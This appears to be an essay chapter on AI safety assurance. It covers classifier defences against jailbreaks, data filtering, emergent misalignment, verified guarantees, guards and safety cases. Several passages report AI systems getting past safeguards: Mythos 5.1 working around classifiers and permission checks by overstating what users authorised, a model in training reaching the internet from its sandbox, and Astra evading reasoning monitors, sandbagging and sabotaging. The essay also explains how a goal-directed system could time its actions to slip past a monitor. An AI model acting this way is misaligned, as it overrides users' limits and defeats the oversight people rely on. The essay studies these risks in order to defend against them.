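Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a Claude model with and without this kind of module. They started from a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which they also called a constitution. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They had a language model write many questions and answers of each kind, then had these translated, reworded and disguised. They trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the question, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

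To test the first version, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that would get answers to all ten of its forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic had installed the classifier wrongly, so up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) got through after it had flagged the answer. This suggests that connecting a module correctly to the rest of the system matters as much as building it well. The first version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

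The researchers then built a more practical version. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that in the main test, of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Running them took 23.7 per cent more computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but that could have been chance. Anthropic let the public attack this version for a week, and 339 people tried. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, but none did so in the first five days.

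The 86 per cent figure is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a random tenth of the prompts that people had written in the first challenge. About 16 per cent succeeded on a model without safety training and about 14 per cent on one with it. Adding the question classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding both reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On these prompts, the module reduced successful jailbreaks far more than the training inside the weights did.

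Testers later found two families of attack that worked because one classifier saw only the question and the other saw only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the question. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, so that only suspicious conversations reach the expensive one. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes internally while it writes. During a month on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of that traffic for closer inspection.

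The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the usual detail.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
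| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1 per cent. The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found so few serious weaknesses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 on average, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent fall in refusals, but that compares the final system with the 0.38 figure from 2025, and the fall within the table is about a third.

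This history looks like patching, with attackers finding gaps and developers closing them. But getting round the classifiers can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other.

The probe also makes it harder to say what counts as a module. It is an addition that developers could remove without changing the model. But it works only because the model's internal states differ between harmful and harmless conversations, and developers have to fit it to each model separately.

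### What a model never learned

Developers can also try to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon by removing that information from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They removed documents related to biological weapons from some models' data. To find these, they first selected documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version they removed all the selected documents, which made up 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of these documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

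The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from how the options look. The researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge.

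Safety training after pretraining can be shallow, and people who have a model's weights can often remove it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their models were also small and weak compared with commercial ones, so the study can't show whether filtering would work as well on a much larger model.

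A developer can evidently build safety into a model with crude tools, such as this filter, which starts from a list of forbidden words. Nobody has to add anything to the model trained on the filtered data, and that model has no separate safeguard that someone could switch off.

Filtering the pretraining data has a serious limit, though. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. An assistant that can search the web could therefore use knowledge it never learned. A safeguard added after pretraining did better on this test, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

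Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Maini and colleagues, in their work on "safety pretraining", and a second team removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. Both found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested the safety-pretraining models themselves and saw no consistent gain in durability. They suspect that dangerous facts are easy to remove because they are precise and appear in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would do little about the machine in Yudkowsky's argument, which is dangerous because of its goals and could look up or work out the facts.

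### When a narrow change spreads

By definition, a patch blocks one bad behaviour and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Programmers can often achieve this in ordinary software, where they can see which lines they are editing, but it is much harder to guarantee in a trained model.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model on thousands of pieces of dangerous plumbing advice, and the model also recommends fraud to people who ask about their careers, although its training included nothing about careers or fraud.

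Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why narrow training can make a model misbehave elsewhere. They first varied the schedule of one such training run, hoping for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also use the model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that how far the damage spreads depends partly on what the model had already learned. Finally, they found that the narrow training had shifted the model's internal activity in fairly similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, as one would expect if a single change were affecting both.

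These results are mostly correlations, and the search for a better schedule covered only one narrow task. They still suggest that patches can be too broad and affect behaviour nobody meant to touch, a problem that Yudkowsky's argument about overly narrow fixes doesn't mention. The effects also vary across topics, so developers who test only a few may miss the ones that got worse.

If bad behaviour spreads from narrow examples, good behaviour may too, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. If it does, post-training could shape a model's whole character without covering every case.

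### How the 2014 argument fares

Yudkowsky doubted that an arbitrary AI engine could be made Friendly afterwards. Developers now turn text predictors into assistants, but this is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because a text predictor is not an arbitrary engine. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn from what people write. As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether an AI could be made to understand human values at all. If Garriga-Alonso is right, pretraining builds in an understanding that the rest of the safety work relies on, even though developers adopted pretraining mainly because it made models capable. A model could still understand human values without acting on them.

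Nobody has built a language model around the idealised utility function that Yudkowsky thought necessary, and most conversations with existing models are harmless. A researcher who teaches AI safety writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, and that very significant scheming has not appeared so far. But they think alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and list dishonesty and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) as unsolved. The prediction is therefore wrong about present systems if it was meant to cover them, though Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that improve themselves.

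The prediction that patching one plan leads to the nearest unpatched one holds well for people who attack classifiers. Incomplete blocking still helped a great deal, because human attackers run out of time and patience and often have to accept a poorer answer. It would not help as much against a perfect optimiser.

In a few cases, the model itself has also got round a block. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, a model in training used a faulty network setting on 20 September to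 get limited internet access from inside its sandbox. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built an emergency stop into the infrastructure that runs its models, so research projects don't have to supply their own.

These cases fit the 2014 argument better than anything in the jailbreak studies does. In each case, something blocked the model's obvious route to completing its task, and the model found another. A model has little chance to do this when a classifier ends the chat, but an agent that keeps working after a refusal is in much the same position as the planner behind Arkin's governor.

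OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives mixed evidence on whether safeguards start to fail as models become more capable. OpenAI, which sells Astra, reports that it was harder to jailbreak and that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But its results also show that one safeguard became weaker. OpenAI monitors the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

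### Misuse and a system with its own goals

In the classifier studies, the attacker is a person and the model has no stake in whether the attack succeeds, which makes defense easier.

Adding a safety classifier to an AI system works partly because its designers know roughly what an attacker wants. Sharma and colleagues could list the kinds of content to forbid because recipes for chemical weapons have recognisable subject matter. A system trying to get money or avoid shutdown might need only ordinary emails and code, and there is no obvious list of topics for training a classifier to detect that.

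The attacker also has to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, that someone following a dangerous process has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6 per cent, so a filter that often fails can still prevent most of the harm. But a system with its own goals may need to succeed only once. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of attempts. If the system acted at random, the monitor would probably catch it on the first try. If it understood the monitor, it could wait for the one case in a hundred that the monitor would miss, and the average would be of little use to its owners.

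The probe has another advantage against outsiders because they can choose the words of a prompt but find it much harder to control the model's internal activity. Nobody knows whether that advantage would hold if the model itself were trying to avoid detection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Controlling written reasoning is different from controlling internal activity, so the finding doesn't show that a model could evade a probe.

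Human testers also have an incentive to disclose what they find, because Anthropic pays them to report it. A system that was hiding its goals would have an incentive to avoid detection, so its good behaviour in tests would be hard to interpret.

Researchers try to study this case by deliberately producing misaligned models in small experiments where they can tell whether a safeguard worked. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, values these models because they let researchers try something, fail and try again. But he expects the crucial problem to be overseeing systems smarter than people, and no experiment has yet included such a system. His colleague Jan Leike told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode".

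## Can a learned system earn high assurance?

An AI system can be aligned without anyone being able to show it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger calls finding out whether a system is aligned "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers teach a model by trial and error, which he compares to training a dog with treats. Because they don't write its goals into it, they have no list of goals to check afterwards.

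Suppose some developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their training has produced a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. They run 10,000 tests, and the model passes them all. If they can't disguise the tests, an aligned model and one that behaves well only in tests would both have passed, so the results are no evidence of alignment and the chance is still 10 per cent.

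### What a trained network lacks

Engineers who build train doors or flight controls write a specification, keep the design simple enough to analyse, and prove that it does what they specified. It is hard to do any of this for a large language model. For example, a housing charity might use one to answer tenants' letters. A tenant might lose their home because of bad advice, but only weeks later, and only if they follow it and a landlord and a judge react in certain ways. A specification would have to define bad advice for every kind of dispute, and a proof would need a mathematical description of the tenant, the landlord and the judge.

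The charity's engineers would also have no readable design to analyse. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system "assured" if there are good reasons to believe it will do certain harmful things very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which it has to act). For the most critical systems, engineers need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, because testing alone can't support such claims. But developers arrive at a learned system's behaviour by experiment, and its inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in systems that must not fail, therefore think it is currently infeasible to assure an AI component by showing that it has no faults.

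Some researchers who are more hopeful about proof agree with them about testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got round its precautions within a day. They add that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure may not keep that record, because other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A very capable AI could change its surroundings far more than a car does, so Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers should assume that conditions will change.

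The history of bridges gives them some hope for AI. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge builders, however, had the advantage of knowing exactly what they wanted a bridge to do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed the most ambitious way to give a learned system high assurance. They define a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which engineers produce from three components:

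- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where engineers are unsure, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.
- **The safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, including how much risk. Ideally, society would decide this by collective deliberation.
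- **The verifier** produces evidence, which other people can check, that the AI satisfies the specification within the world model.

The strongest possible result is a proof that the system will meet the specification for every input. If nobody can find one, the verifier may still be able to establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Failing that, it may estimate such a limit using a method that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

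The verifier shows that P<sub>M</sub>(violation of S) ≤ ε, where S is the specification, ε is a small number and P<sub>M</sub> is the probability in the world model M. The bound also holds in the real world if M includes everything that matters.

### A water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the pump in a factory's rainwater tank. Every hour, the network receives the water level, a whole number from 0 to 10, and switches the pump on or off. The tank starts half full and overflows if the level goes above 10.

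In the world model, at most one unit of water enters each hour, and a working pump removes four. The pump has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, independently of other hours. The specification requires the chance of an overflow in a year to be no more than one in 100,000.

The verifier runs the network on levels 8, 9 and 10 and confirms that it switches the pump on each time. The tank can then overflow only if the pump fails for three hours in a row. The probability of this is one in a billion for any given three hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of an overflow in a year is at most 8,760 in a billion, or about one in 114,000, which meets the specification.

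Nobody had to understand the network's weights, because the verifier could try every input that mattered. The verifier couldn't try them all if the network received a camera picture of the tank instead. Even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, so the verifier would have to analyze what happens inside the network.

Suppose that the real pump is out of action for one hour in a thousand, as the model says, but that it always breaks down for a whole day at a time. It would break down 0.365 times a year on average, with about a 31 per cent chance of at least one breakdown in a year. A wet day without the pump would fill the tank even from empty, so if it rained during every breakdown, the yearly chance of an overflow would be the same. The verifier's calculation would still be correct for the modelled pump, but the real pump would behave differently.

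### Objections to the guarantee

As the pump example shows, a guarantee is only as good as its world model. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something disastrous, the total risk could be as high as about 1 per cent, even if a proof puts the risk within the model below one in a billion. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow for this by using several world models, or a probability distribution over them, and by overestimating what could go wrong. If the tank's engineers had included a model with day-long breakdowns, the controller would have failed verification, and they might have bought a second pump.

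In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, their co-author Nora Ammann suggests that engineers also monitor whether incoming observations still fit the model. That would help with errors that show up gradually, but not if the first sign of an error is a catastrophe. A strong optimiser makes the problem worse, because if it searches for the highest-scoring plan that passes verification, it may well find one whose harm the model leaves out, just as it finds the harmful plan that nobody thought to ban.

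The specification may also leave out a harm. The tank's specification covers flooding but lets the controller pump away water that firefighters will need. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally. They reply that theorists have proposed definitions of both, that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, and that a system could be required to meet several specifications at once. Engineers might also obtain specifications through a learning process, but then they would need assurance about what that process had learned.

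A further objection is that methods for verifying software worked only for fairly small systems, according to t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, a German news report from August 2024. Bengio answered that advanced systems are so complex that people have no choice but to use AI to protect themselves from AI.

The word "guaranteed" is even stronger than "safe", which Yudkowsky considered an overstatement. As defined, the guarantee is quantitative and holds only relative to a world model. But many people will hear the name without the definition, and a company could easily put it in an advertisement. Dalrymple and colleagues claim only that their research could plausibly produce such guarantees. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals "speculative".

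### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, put £59 million into testing the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, with Bengio as scientific lead. They wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether other AI agents were safe to use in areas such as transport and energy.

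They also wanted practical demonstrations. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on guarantees for AI in particular industries. One Oxford project was for software to coordinate millions of car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on the electricity grid. The devices would learn to make local decisions while working together. Companies had not adopted this kind of learning for the grid because it lacked safety guarantees.

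In November 2025, ARIA abandoned a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the team would have developed were therefore likely to arrive without it. The agency moved £18 million from this work to mathematical tools that any AI system could use.

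Two months later he sounded much less hopeful about reliable AI. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the Guardian people can't assume advanced systems are reliable, and that the science needed for this was "not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommended controlling and mitigating the downsides instead. His doubt was about timing, so he may still believe that such a science is possible. But it is telling that the proposal's lead author doubted it would be ready in time.

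Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus first on cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme still covers some systems that contain neural networks, such as a network that controls a power grid. But much of its work now concerns software that AI writes rather than the AI itself. Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall (software that controls traffic between networks) with a proof of its security. He modelled the work on HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the helicopter that resisted professional hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

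An AI system could write a high-assurance firewall without having high assurance itself. It would submit the code with a proof that the code is correct, and a small program that people already trust would check each step. If the proof passed, it wouldn't matter whether the AI was honest or well-meaning. Dalrymple added that this check would be much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because the proof has to cover all cases.

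Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, so they will need to check both very carefully.

### Whether AI has made proof cheaper

The saving in labor would have to be large. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a task estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks. Verifying that much code at the rate people achieved with the seL4 microkernel would take about 37 person-years.

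There is good reason to expect AI to help, since checking a proof is often far easier than finding one. Ammann gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system settles down. For a pendulum with friction, the energy is such a function. Engineers who show that the energy keeps falling until the pendulum stops know that it will come to rest, without having to calculate every swing. Writing a similar function by hand may be hopeless for a grid that a neural network controls, but an AI system could learn one, and a much simpler program could check it.

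So far, ARIA has mostly expressed hopes about the cost of verification. Dalrymple said that AI might make verification "faster and cheaper", but Ammann wrote six months later that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace with the AI agents that write it. AI may already have made particular proofs cheaper, but verification was evidently still a bottleneck in May 2026.

### Guards around an untrusted component

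Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid having to prove much about the AI by treating it as an unreliable component and putting simpler systems, or guards, around it to catch its mistakes. A guard may use some AI, but then it needs a simpler guard, and the last one should be conventional engineering with strong assurance. Engineers have long used similar methods when a critical system had to include commercial software of uncertain quality. Fisher recommends a verified monitor with a simple backup, which follows the same principle.

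The factory could apply this to its tank by adding a float valve that opens a drain when the water gets too high. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake ten times a year and the valve sticks once in 10,000 uses. The tank would overflow about once in a thousand years, even though nobody trusts the network. This assumes that the valve is no more likely to stick when the network makes a mistake.

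A float can measure water, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining different kinds of detector and assessing each under narrowly defined conditions. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million if their mistakes were independent. But if a tenth of each detector's misses happen in thick fog, where both fail, the pair will miss at least one pedestrian in 10,000.

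A guard also requires a clear definition of failure. The housing charity could block letters that contain threats, but a guard that reliably recognised bad legal advice would have to be nearly as capable as the assistant. Even correct components can interact badly, as Bloomfield and Rushby say happened in many large accidents. They think AI makes this more likely because abilities such as language connect it to far more people and institutions than its designers may notice.

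If some failures are acceptable, people can recover and learn from them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect to rely more on recovery and learning as AI becomes more general. They warn that this doesn't work directly for systems that are too important to fail, including those that pose existential risks. For those, they would use the same techniques to give early warnings and detect near misses, so people can intervene before a system reaches a critical stage. They can therefore offer strong assurance for a tank and perhaps for a car, but not for the kind of AI that MIRI had in mind.

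### Safety cases for frontier AI

A developer can still write a safety case, as the engineers did for the train doors, and argue that its evidence is enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI, the most advanced systems, "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had earlier proposed that developers explain why they consider the risk of developing or deploying such systems acceptable.

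On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models got limited internet access during training, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

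The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the guidelines:

- Developers should check training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks.
- They should measure whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- They should hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise what it is doing.
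- They should use partly trained models to look for ways out of the sandbox, and then close the gaps.
- They should store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, so a developer that followed all of them would still need a separate argument for releasing the model.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on these events, adds that OpenAI wants staff to put their dissents in writing, and its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist to give their approval. The commentary says that doing all of this properly would put developers far ahead of where they were. But it expresses doubt that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and raises a concern about the habit of enumerating risks, similar to Yudkowsky's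 concern about patching a list of threats.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its processes. It also said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on sandboxes and security. This is essentially the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But the guards they recommend should end in something simple that engineers fully understand, and a modern computing cluster with its networks is far more complicated than a float valve. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the system to look for weaknesses, which is useful but still a kind of testing.

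These cases fall short of classical high assurance. Developers have no complete specification of good behaviour and can't read the model's design. They can list good practices, but these don't provide a justified limit on how often the system will fail, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider essential to assurance. The reviewers OpenAI mentions are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, whereas an engineer would want somebody independent to look for mistakes.

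Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Most of those incidents were presumably minor. But even if Anthropic could prove that serious failures occur in no more than one in 10,000 completions, that limit would be 100 times looser than one in a million and 100,000 times looser than the one-in-a-billion level that engineers expect of the most critical systems.

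### What MIRI meant by assurance

MIRI may not have been aiming for such numbers. In 2022 Soares wrote that he doubted people would be able to prove much about the AI systems that mattered. He added that pushing for proofs had never seemed particularly fruitful to him, and that people often mistook proofs for a key part of MIRI's strategy.

Soares also gave a low standard for "safe", which he said he took from Yudkowsky. An AGI would count as safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. It would also have to be capable enough to end the period in which other AIs might destroy the world, since a useless system can be harmless. Soares thought that anyone who could build such a system would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the risk much further. He compared it to a circuit that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the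 time. If its errors are independent, the majority answer from 10,001 runs will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because a deployment that kills over a billion people can't be rerun.

The misconception about proof is understandable, because in 2014 MIRI's own director wanted the strongest guarantees possible and hoped that an AGI might have a small, verified core like seL4. Soares was giving his own view of the institute's past, so his statement doesn't show that nobody at MIRI had shared that hope.

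Soares's statement weakens the case for "high-assurance" as a description of the institute's work. When Yudkowsky suggested the name, he wanted people to imagine designing a system from scratch to support certain guarantees. Soares's statement is compatible with designing from scratch, and guarantees don't have to be proofs. But to an engineer the name also implies unusually strong evidence. A system that barely met Soares's standard would have a risk of disaster as high as one in two, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a rare failure is one in a million.

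## Which harms should the name cover?

The harms that "AI safety" covers depend on how people define the term. Work on sexism in hiring software is included if the term means preventing any harm from AI, but not if it means preventing human extinction.

The people behind four invented projects might all apply for the same AI safety grant. Auditors check whether a hiring system rejects more women than equally qualified men. Engineers make a self-driving car better at recognising pedestrians in the rain. Biologists test whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. A theorist works out when an AI system would have a reason to deceive the people training it. Who gets the grant could depend on how the funder defines AI safety.

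### Any harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition that includes all four. Under their "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think that many AI safety researchers would agree if asked, but that these researchers often act as though the field were only about catastrophes that future systems might cause.

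Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of how people use the term now. They judge a concept by whether it explains why the projects that people already regard as central belong to one field, and whether using it would help reduce harm.

Much of the accepted work consists of experiments on existing models, such as finding out how they work inside or whether odd inputs can fool them. This work has no special connection with catastrophe, so a definition limited to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude it. Such a definition would also separate problems that have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained such things. But a definition even wider than theirs would admit research that has nothing to do with harm, and they doubt that the work in the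 field would then have anything in common.

To apply the test of reducing harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They argue that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two pass over some good projects and ignore some experts. They also expect that restricting the field to catastrophes would encourage gatekeeping. For example, two teams could run similar experiments on an existing model, but only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing AI safety.

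This argument is nearly true by definition. A community that ranks projects correctly can't do worse by having more of them to choose from. But ranking them correctly is difficult. Suppose the theorist's work would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and would probably deserve the money more than the hiring audit. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the average falls to eight lives. People who disagree about extinction would therefore disagree about the ranking, much as they now disagree about the name.

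Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. They reply that such work would keep its priority if it deserved to, though they suspect it doesn't. Their definition doesn't settle that dispute, but both sides would at least have to argue about the merits of particular projects.

Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* also raises a practical objection, that no agency or profession has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI. The people who guard against biological weapons probably shouldn't also have to make sure that image generators reflect ethnic diversity. This is a good reason to have specialists, and it counts against Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. It is a weaker reason for a narrow name, because a broad name can cover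 separate specialties, as "medicine" covers surgery and psychiatry.

The Safety Conception still leaves out many moral questions about AI. Research on preventing a bank's AI system from wrongly refusing loans is AI safety, but research on what justice requires for someone who was wrongly refused mostly falls outside it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude research on how AI could improve people's lives, for example through new forms of political representation. They count the concentration of power in private hands as a harm to reduce, but think that questions about whether power is legitimate aren't naturally described in terms of harm.

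### Existential safety

Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, and David Krueger wanted a separate name for preventing extinction, and in 2020 they wrote a long report on "existential safety". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes a podcast from that year in which Critch explained why. He said that talking about "AI safety" became normal around 2015 and 2016, and people worried about extinction began using the term as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because it had previously been hard to talk about bad outcomes at all. But by 2020 he had heard many people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", and he asked what could count as AI safety if preventing car crashes didn't.

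Krueger thinks people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make concern about extinction respectable by grouping it with things like preventing car crashes. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and three others, which is about harmful accidents caused by badly designed AI systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets out five problems, all of which could arise with a hypothetical delivery robot in a hospital. The robot might knock over a drip stand because its goal mentions only deliveries (a negative side effect), or mark parcels as delivered when they aren't (reward hacking). Staff may have time to check only a few of its trips (the problem of scalable oversight). The robot might try a shortcut through an operating theatre to see whether that route is faster (unsafe exploration), or misread the signs when it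 moves to another hospital (distributional shift).

None of this requires a superintelligence, although a robot that ignores drip stands is like a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips in that both disregard whatever their goals leave out. Steinhardt, at least, apparently saw the broad approach as a research strategy and not a way to disguise concern about superintelligence, though the similarity makes the paper easy to read that way. When he spoke to MIRI in 2014, he already favoured working up to the problem from ordinary engineering failures.

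Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, remembers the history differently. She told Semafor that "AI safety" has always included a hodgepodge of issues and that some people want to make it narrower. She and Krueger may both be right about the people they know. Muehlhauser suggested "AGI safety" in 2014 as a replacement for "Friendly AI", so in his circle "safety" began with the narrow concern. Nelson had in mind academic researchers and the teams at technology companies that deal with abuse of their products.

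Critch uses "existential safety" to mean only preserving humanity's existence. Bostrom's "existential risk" includes disasters that permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become, and Burden and colleagues' definition is also broader than Critch's. Critch prefers the stricter meaning because people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on which futures would be equally bad. He calls the other large dangers "societal-scale risks" and still wants people to work on them.

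However, Critch takes a broad view of what could cause extinction. He understands "safety" as usually meaning the prevention of something sudden, like a crash, but extinction might also come gradually from many AI systems that each do what their owners want, just as drivers who all dislike pollution still pollute the air together. He thinks this is more likely than extinction from a failure to align individual systems. To prevent it, he would draw on what people usually call AI ethics, which includes principles for getting many parties to work together without harming each other. The hiring audit might therefore contribute indirectly to existential safety, though that isn't its purpose.

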